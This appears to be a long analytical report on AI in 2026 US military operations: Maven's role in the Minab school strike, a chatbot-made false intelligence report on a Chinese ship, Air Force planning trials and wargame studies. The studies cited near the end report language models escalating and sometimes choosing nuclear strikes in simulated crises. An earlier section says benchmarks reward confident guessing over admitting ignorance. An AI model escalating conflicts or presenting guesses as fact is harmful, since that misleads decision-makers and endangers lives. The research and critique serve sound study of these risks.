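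None of this shows what Maven did with the school. The New York Times' sources said that officers created the coordinates, and they did not mention Maven at that step. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. The wrong label was older than the software, and no account suggests that Maven's image recognition, whose accuracy varies greatly with conditions, classified a playground as a barracks.

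Claude, Anthropic's large language model, had been part of Maven since late 2024. The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Other accounts give it a smaller role. The New York Times writes that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls it an add-on that connects Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents.

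The smaller role seems more likely, since Maven could already combine data and assess damage before it included any language model. But the distinction may matter little in practice, because an officer who receives a ranked list of points of interest during a war could easily treat it as a list of suggested targets.

There is no public evidence that Claude handled the Minab entry. If it had, an accurate summary of the entry would have described a military site. A language model that also had the school's website might well have pointed out the contradiction, but only if somebody had set up the system to check for contradictions.

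### Human error or reliance on AI

In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably a common human mistake and unlikely to have come from new technology. In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes too far, because the investigators named reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes.

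| | Officials in March | Bloomberg in September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong label | Outdated DIA data | Outdated data, and a 2019 correction that never reached the main database |
| Role of AI | Probably none | Staff used Maven to do in minutes work that had taken hours, and some expected it to flag stale intelligence |
| Why nobody caught the error | Not yet known | Time pressure, old imagery, reliance on AI and staff cuts |

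Officials in March were explaining where the wrong label came from, and it did not come from AI. Bloomberg's sources were also explaining why the label had not been corrected before the strike. If staff assumed the intelligence was sound because Maven had not flagged it, they made an omission error, as Skitka's students did when they missed events that their aid failed to announce. Bloomberg's account does not establish how many people expected a flag, or whether any of them worked on Minab.

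Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is consistent with the officials' account, but some users expected Maven to check the intelligence, while Palantir thought that was the users' job.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. This is a good argument for using such tools, but nobody is known to have used them on Minab, so we can infer little from it about the AI the military was relying on.

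The staff cuts are the hardest part of Bloomberg's account to assess. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Wes Bryant, formerly of the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said the list was already known to be out of date while he was there. The cuts therefore did not create the problem, but they removed some of the people trying to fix it.

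### The warnings that commanders bypassed

*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) summarises a July CNN report in which three sources said senior officials had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

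This seems inconsistent with staff waiting for Maven to flag old intelligence. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different system, or reached commanders but not the staff who worked on the targets. Staff who assumed that Maven would catch stale data trusted the software too much, whereas commanders who dismissed accurate alerts about old data trusted it too little.

The alerts may also have been too general to help much. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than ten years old. If a large share of the list carried the same warning, a commander could not have used it to tell which building had become a school. The warning was still a good reason to check the whole list, or to postpone strikes on the targets with the oldest intelligence.

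### An unpublished investigation

As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to O'Connor. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were demanding its release by July. After its mistaken 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

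Cohen's sources said the military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence about a strike. One American official defended this, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the failures went back years and needed more study. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight its investigators gave to AI.

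### How an old label becomes a current target

Maven could have worked as designed and still helped to select a school. If its rankings, coordinates and choice of weapons were all perfect but 1% of the entries in the target database were wrong, a list of 1,000 targets would include about ten mistakes, and better software at the later stages would not remove them. The true share of wrong entries is not public. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Washington Post that supplying accurate and current data had been the "biggest challenge" since the project's early days.

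Maven's display may make such mistakes harder to see. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven for replacing "eight or nine systems" with a single display. That saves time, but an analyst who has to open a database from the 1980s is likely to notice its age, while a label from 2013 and a radar signal from this morning can look equally current on a shared map. Just Security raises the possibility that software carried the old label into the strike plan "with a false aura of analytical confidence". This part of the explanation is plausible but unproven, because what the display showed for Minab is not public.

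A single date beside each entry would not fully solve the problem, because the date of the satellite image, the date a person last judged what the building was for, and the date somebody last edited the record can all be different. If an officer adds new coordinates to an old entry, the record has a recent edit date even though nobody has reconsidered the label. The most important provenance information is when a person last judged the building's use, and on what evidence.

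A faster targeting process gives people fewer chances to notice outdated data. In the usual process, according to Defense One, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff assemble possible targets and a no-strike list. Specialists then match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, planners write a war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders. Each time people pass a target along by hand, someone has a chance to look at a recent picture of it. Maven shortens these steps, and Defense One concludes that targets moved through faster than people could check them.

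However, outdated data can also lead to mistaken strikes when targeting is slow. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. At Minab, too, the label remained in place after several reviews.

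Repeated reviews help much less when they all use the same evidence. If three reviewers each catch 80% of wrong labels independently, only 0.8% get past all three. If all three consult the same database entry and make the same judgement, 20% get through, as they would with one reviewer. The military lawyer's review has the same weakness. Just Security points out that a legal opinion based on the DIA's label would not have exposed the error.

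There was time for a better check. If comparing the label with a recent image took 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about a week for six people. The building at Minab had been a school for about ten years, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" choosing targets before the war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

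### Lindsay on the institutions behind automation

The political scientist Jon Lindsay offers a broader explanation in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, which he wrote before the Iran war. He argues that AI has succeeded in business because businesses have plentiful data, repeat tasks often enough to learn from them, and operate under laws that keep their surroundings fairly stable. War tends to undermine these conditions because it is rare, confusing and lawless. An army that wants automation to work therefore has to build institutions that supply them.

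Lindsay distinguishes substitutes, which replace a job, from complements, which become more valuable when something else gets cheaper. Cheaper bread, for example, increases demand for butter. By the same reasoning, when software makes target lists easier to produce, the people who verify targets and maintain databases become more valuable. The Pentagon had been losing both groups. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the jobs.

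Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. A headquarters can count the targets it has struck much more easily than it can check how many of them were correctly identified in the database.

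Lindsay also revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas observed that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter. Missile-defence software would have to work the first time, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The comparison with Maven is only partial, because Maven had years of use before 2026. But the opening day against Iran tested target checking at a new scale, and the repairs came afterwards.

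The Minab strike supports Lindsay's argument about institutions better than his argument about war, because most of the failure was in record-keeping. Iran had not disguised the school, and the database went out of date in peacetime, when analysts had years to correct it.

### More AI checks

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more open-source information and has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. Palantir says the new functions check for reasons to disqualify a target and for errors "that human review missed".

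The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind could already flag old data and prompt further checks, so the failure was partly due to how people had configured the system. If so, some improvement may come from using these existing functions.

The new checks help more when they are independent of the original error. A model that rereads the DIA's entry and confirms that it describes a naval facility adds nothing. Comparing the entry with a new satellite picture or searching for the address on a public map is much more independent, and either would probably have revealed the error at Minab. But an enemy could create a website for a school that does not exist, and a remote clinic may have no website. When sources contradict each other, a person should therefore review the case instead of letting the system settle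 it automatically.

False alarms are less of a problem here than in target detection. Suppose ten targets in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and the new check flags nine of them along with 5% of the correct ones. Analysts would have about 59 flagged targets to examine, of which only nine would be real mistakes. That 15% precision would be disastrous for choosing what to bomb, but it is quite good for choosing what to review, because 59 reviews of 15 minutes each take about 15 hours and could prevent nine wrongful strikes.

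A mistake that the new checks miss could be more dangerous than before. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence even when it had no reliable way to do so, and they have more reason to expect it now. A commander might assume that an unflagged target has been verified and cut human review further. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot know whether its AI tools make things better or worse unless it assesses the results of its strikes. To measure how well the new checks work, Central Command would need people to examine a random sample of the targets that Maven did not flag.

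Maven also cannot correct the official database. When it identifies a school at a site labeled as military, someone still has to get the entry changed, and that step failed in 2019. If the entry isn't changed, the old label can reappear in the next list of targets.

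## The false report about a Chinese ship: chatbots in intelligence analysis

During the same war, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had written with the help of a chatbot. The report was wrong from the start, unlike the database entry for the Minab school, which had once been correct.

On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It described a false intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring and warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

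### From a cargo list to a boarding party

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

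The military began preparing to intercept the ship, four anonymous sources told CNN. Two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to the passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely, found that AI had helped generate it and that it was wrong about the cargo, and called off the boarding.

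One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says, more cautiously, that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

### What is still unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the ship's destination is also unknown. Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot or established whether it was a commercial or government product. Knowing which it was might not explain much, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

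Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is also unclear how officials caught the error. They may have done a routine check, or somebody may have happened to find the claim odd and asked where it came from. A routine check would probably catch the next false report too, but officials might miss it if they caught this one by chance.

Many outlets repeated the story, but their accounts rest on CNN's four sources, so the amount of coverage doesn't make it more certain. Some details changed in the retelling. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas CNN says officials discovered this about the analyst's work. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command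 Pacific in Hawaii, while Ynet says only that the information came from there.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the incident. An official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats every day and remains committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans. According to the agency's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), Beijing had not commented by 19 September. On the day the story appeared, President Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House over what he called fake news. He did not say whether this story was a reason.

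*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in Chinese state media, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who said that faster analysis becomes risky when speed takes precedence over verification. CNN's sources had a similar concern, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). They warned that pressure for speed could lead analysts to accept a chatbot's conclusions without enough checking. They also said that similar errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies but gave no count, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate.

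### Why language models produce false statements

The Maritime Executive calls the mistake a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The model learns grammar and common facts very well because they follow patterns that recur many times. An arbitrary fact that appears once, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern. The model still learns the form of a birthday, so it can produce a plausible but incorrect date.

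According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains from answering if

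$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > t.$$

With a confidence threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 60% sure scores higher on average by abstaining. Boarding a foreign ship because of a false report would be a very serious mistake, so an analyst would want a high threshold.

Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much abstaining can matter. They come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The models answered them from memory.

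| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

When GPT-5-thinking-mini gave an answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with about 24% for o4-mini. An analyst who saw only the answers would therefore be much better off with GPT-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini is slightly better by the usual measure.

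Newer models have replaced both, and The Maritime Executive notes that recent ones fabricate less. Error rates on hard trivia are also a poor guide to how often a model misreads a manifest. The comparison is useful mainly for showing that two models with almost the same accuracy can differ threefold in how many false statements they make.

### Retrieved documents

A ship's manifest would probably not be in any model's training text, so the analyst's chatbot had to work from documents. Many systems do this through retrieval. Software splits a collection of documents into passages, picks those that best match the user's question, and adds them to the text the model receives. The model then writes an answer from these passages, often with links to the ones it used. Retrieval helps a great deal with facts the model never learned, and it gives the reader sources to check.

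Retrieving sources doesn't remove errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that retrieve court cases and statutes. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from four popular assistants. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems.

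These were consumer assistants and legal products from 2024 and 2025, and a current model with good search tools would probably do better. But the same kinds of failure could affect a report about the ship. The software can retrieve a passage about another vessel with a similar name. The model can also overlook a "not" or a "possibly", or add a detail that isn't in the documents.

A chatbot can also join true statements into a false conclusion, a particular danger when it combines public and secret material. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, a public export-control list says that some vacuum pumps can be used to enrich uranium, and an intercepted message links a company with the buyer's name to a weapons programme. All three documents may be accurate, but the pumps could still be an ordinary model for a food factory, and the buyer could be a different company with the same name.

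"Hallucination" may therefore be the wrong word for what happened in the spring. CNN's sources said that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, which could mean that it invented the components or misread a real entry. An analyst can catch an invented item by looking for it in the manifest, but a misread item will be there, and catching that mistake requires someone who knows what the item is for.

Either mistake is more serious because few cargoes contain nuclear weapons components. Suppose analysts ask a chatbot about 10,000 cargoes, one of which contains them. If the chatbot identifies that one but also wrongly reports components in 0.1% of the others, it raises about ten false alarms for one real discovery. Only about 9% of its alarms are correct, even though it judges 99.9% of the cargoes correctly.

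### Confidence in words and in numbers

A model can write a fluent, definite sentence about an invented fact as easily as about a real one, so such a sentence is not evidence that the model is likely to be right. Users can instead ask the model for the percentage chance that it is right, but that figure may be badly calibrated.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested this with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects. They asked each model for an answer and for its confidence in that answer. OpenAI's o1 got fewer than one in ten questions right, and its stated confidence typically exceeded its accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. This overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and later models score far higher. Still, an analyst is most likely to need a warning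 when a question is unusually hard, and these models gave almost no warning that their answers might be wrong.

### How analysts grade sources

Intelligence services developed ways of handling unreliable information long before chatbots existed. NATO countries use a two-part grade. A letter from A to F rates the source, where A means completely reliable and F means nobody can judge its reliability. A number from 1 to 6 rates the information itself, where 1 means other sources confirm it and 6 means nobody can judge whether it is true. An informant with an excellent record who passes on an unlikely rumour might get a B5. The separate grades stop the informant's record from making the rumour look true.

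American intelligence agencies also have written standards for the analysis they produce from such information. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate the evidence from their own assumptions and judgements, and explain how uncertain they are. The standards tie common words to probabilities, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. They treat confidence in a judgement as separate, because an analyst can think something likely based on very thin evidence.

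A chatbot's conclusion is hard to grade under this scheme. The letter grade depends on a track record, and a chatbot may have a good record at summarising shipping documents and none at recognising centrifuge parts. Its record may also stop applying when the developer updates the model. More importantly, the chatbot isn't a source. If it draws a conclusion from five documents, the evidence is still only those five documents, and the conclusion needs the same justification as one a junior analyst drew from them.

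Confusing the two can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a chatbot's mistake goes into a report, the report goes into a database, and another analyst's chatbot retrieves it a week later. The second analyst now seems to have confirmation from a separate report. Analysts have long had this problem, which they call circular reporting, and software that searches every classified file at once could make it more common.

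### How the claim gained authority

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the ship report's familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Ynet adds that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. That habit is sensible when somebody fills in a standard report by hand, because they have to consult the sources for each line. When software does the formatting, a report can look the same even if nobody has consulted the sources.

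The wording can also harden at each step. This version continues the invented example of the vacuum pumps.

| Stage | What the text says |
|---|---|
| Documents | The cargo includes vacuum pumps; some such pumps can be used for enrichment; a company with the buyer's name has links to a weapons programme |
| Chatbot's answer | The cargo is consistent with components for a nuclear weapons programme |
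| Intelligence report | The ship is carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme |
| Planner's briefing | Seize the nuclear components |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the buyer is the company in the intercept, a 40% chance that the pumps are of the right type, and a 70% chance that they are for weapons if both are true. The claim then has a 14% chance of being correct. The phrase "consistent with" is still accurate at 14%. The sentence in the third row no longer expresses any uncertainty, and a planner who receives only that sentence cannot recover it.

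It is not public whether the real report listed its sources or mentioned the chatbot. Officials found out about the AI only when they looked deeper, which suggests that the report did not make its use obvious. They would have found out sooner from a label like the one the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now puts on products made with AI, but if nearly every report carries the label, readers will soon stop checking when they see it. Links from each claim to the passage behind it would be more useful, because a planner who could open the manifest with one click might have asked what the item was.

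CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is quickly expanding access to the tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles already require military AI to be traceable, which in this case would mean that a reader could find out how the report's conclusion came about.

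### Mistakes before chatbots

Analysts made errors like this one long before they had AI. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, largely because of a soil sample that the CIA believed contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. Some officials kept defending the strike, but no convincing evidence emerged that the factory had made weapons.

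The case for invading Iraq in 2003 also depended partly on a shipment. The CIA thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew much more about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Their objection was in the classified assessment of October 2002. The people who prepared the public version, working without AI, mentioned only that some specialists disagreed, so readers couldn't tell that the dissenters included the government's own centrifuge experts.

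Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a programme on wargames and crisis simulation at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, accepts the comparison. A former Air Force intelligence officer, she told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't explain the uncertainty in their data or even ask where it came from. But she said that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and that the analyst can see much less of where the information came from.

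The ship incident fits her argument in one respect. The claims about Iraq passed through several agencies over many months, and experts objected in writing. As far as CNN's account shows, one analyst used AI twice to produce the ship report, and no colleague may have been in a position to object before it circulated. But officials caught the false report before anybody boarded the ship, whereas they did not correct the claims about the tubes or the factory in Sudan in time. Four people's account of one near miss can't show whether AI has made such mistakes more frequent.

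Schneider's point about visibility also depends on how people build and use the software. A chatbot that gives only a conclusion shows less than a typical human report, but one that links every sentence to a source passage could show more than most human reports if someone opens the links.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who made a commission error by passing on the chatbot's wrong answer, though CNN does not report how much the analyst checked. That term does not fit the commanders, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. They trusted what looked like a colleague's report, much as Captain Rogers on the Vincennes trusted what his officers told him about the airliner's altitude. Training the commanders to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped unless somebody had also told them that AI had contributed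 to the report.

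## Software that recommends actions: simulated crises and Air Force planning trials

Officials could test the claim about the Chinese ship by finding out what was on board. A recommendation to seize the ship would have been harder to test, because its merit also depended on how China would react. Other recommendations are easier to test. For example, planners can check whether a plan to refuel a bomber in flight leaves it enough fuel to get home. The US Air Force has scored planning software on problems like this, but researchers who put language models through simulated crises have no right answers to score them against.

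### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. After the first trial, in Las Vegas, a colonel said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The figures from the second and third trials are more informative than this comment.

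In the second trial, software and human teams had to work out how to strike a set of targets with an assigned mix of aircraft and weapons. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports a conference speech about the trial by Major General Robert Claude. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it roughly 400 times faster per plan. But he added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", a remark TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports, and that people would have to stay involved for the foreseeable future.

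The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was as accurate as the human teams after only two weeks of development. Both accounts can be true if some of the human plans were also unworkable.

In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of the invalid ones apparently had the same cause. Developers can fix such an error quickly once they find it, but until then the software keeps repeating it. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of each 300 would be invalid, many for the same reason.

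Someone also has to find the bad plans. If an officer needs two minutes to check each one, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than the human teams took to write theirs. Most of the time saved is lost unless checking is fast. A second program could reject plans that break known limits on fuel or range, but it would miss any fault it wasn't programmed to check for.

### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

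Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes the third trial, in which American, Canadian and British operators tried out tools from seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force unit that hosted the event. The problems to be solved were broader than in the second trial and included moving aircraft between bases and dealing with cyberattacks.

| | Second trial | Third trial |
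|---|---|---|
| Software's time | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under a minute |
| Human time | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Software's workable plans | On a par with humans | 97% for the best tool |
| Human workable plans | On a par with software | 48% |

Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, does not say who judged the plans, how many they judged, or whether they knew which ones came from software. Those details matter more than usual because the host unit had also entered a tool.

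The 97% is also the best tool's score, compared with typical human performance. Picking the best of several scores exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose that all seven tools had a true rate of 90% and that judges scored 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 97% by chance alone. The gap between 97% and 48% is far too large for such luck to explain, but a unit that bought the winning tool should expect it to do somewhat worse than 97%. The Air Force would give a better idea of the technology by publishing all seven scores.

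The human figure is surprisingly low. If more than half of trained planners' plans were unworkable in normal work, someone would have to catch most of them before take-off. The teams in the trial may have been working on unfamiliar problems, or without the later checks a real headquarters would apply. If so, the trial fairly compared first drafts but not finished plans.

"Workable" is also a modest standard, because two plans can both satisfy every limit on fuel, timing and weapons even if one would lose three aircraft and the other none. Judges can also check a plan only against the limits included in the trial. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the tools would cope with a storm.

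Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, said his team observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. A plan with no invented facts can still be wrong, for example if it has a tanker arriving ten minutes late.

One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools as a starting point. She said some outputs were "about 80% solutions". Using them this way seems sensible, because someone who expects to finish a draft will read it closely. But more trust is good only if operators still reject the bad plans, and Henley gives no figures on how often they did.

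### The case for ammunition and air schedules

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that armed forces have concentrated on using decision-support software to find targets and have neglected staff work that could benefit just as much. They look for tasks that require a lot of data, coordination and labour, and that delay everything else. Their two examples are supplying artillery units with ammunition and scheduling air strikes.

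Maven has sped up artillery targeting so much that guns could run out of shells. To resupply them, planners forecast how much each unit will fire, find out what it has left, order more and choose a route. Units report their stocks in a form that has a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners piece the rest together from calls, emails and spreadsheets. Maven already lists the planned targets, so it could estimate ammunition demand directly. If it also had data on stocks, transport and road conditions, it could keep a draft resupply order up to date for a commander to approve.

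Air strikes are more complicated to plan. The American process takes 72 hours and often covers hundreds of targets. Planners match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, escorts, tankers and radio frequencies. If one match proves impossible, they may have to redo several others. They agree on much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters can end up with different versions, which risks strikes on civilians or friendly troops. One of the two authors watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated in 2003 at waiting days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent.

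Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would have people judge how to fly a mission. They think software is best suited to allocating aircraft, which resembles the scheduling delivery companies do, and to writing the long, rigidly formatted orders that follow.

These jobs suit software partly because mistakes in them are easy to recognise, such as shells that don't arrive or two flights assigned to the same tanker at the same moment. A unit would learn within days whether a resupply tool worked, whereas an army may never learn whether a man on a target list was a militant. Quick feedback would let developers correct errors and give users a realistic idea of when to trust the tool.

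The proposal is still a forecast, because neither system exists and there are no error rates to compare with those of the current process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect obtaining the data to be harder than writing the software, since individual units keep much of the data in their own files. If the stock reports put into Maven were inaccurate, planners would also send ammunition to the wrong place more quickly. Scheduling air strikes also overlaps with targeting. Cutting the 72 hours would make air power more responsive, but it could leave less time to catch an outdated entry like the one for Minab.

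### Language models in simulated crises

A commander deciding whether to threaten a rival has no instrument like a fuel gauge to consult. Researchers have used wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict, to study what language models recommend in such situations.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that tested five models in a simulation. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 days. Each day, every copy could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no triggering event. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began peacefully.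 They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No humans played this version of the game, so the study can't show whether the models escalated more than people would have.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models, which simulated teams playing the same game. (The shorter conference version covers 107 experts in 21 teams.) In the game, an American aircraft carrier group faced a swarm of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and killed Chinese crew members.

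GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models chose to hold fire until fired upon more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets. The designers deliberately built a game with no best move, so a model that disagreed with the experts wasn't necessarily wrong, and these counts are not a sound basis for ranking the models.

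A more damaging result is that telling the models the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. A staff that used these models to predict how different leaders might react would have received much the same prediction for each. The simulated discussions also had a "farcical harmony", with little real disagreement.

### Asking the same question twice

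When a scenario has no right answer, researchers can still test whether a model gives the same advice when asked again. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested five models this way on the Taiwan scenario in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

Comparing free text is difficult, because two answers can share few words and mean the same thing. The researchers used a program that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. It then matches the words of one answer to the closest ones in the other and produces a similarity score, $B$, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For each set of 20 answers, they averaged the dissimilarity over all 190 pairs:

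$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - B(a_i, a_j)\bigr)$$

To interpret the scores, the researchers altered some unrelated texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

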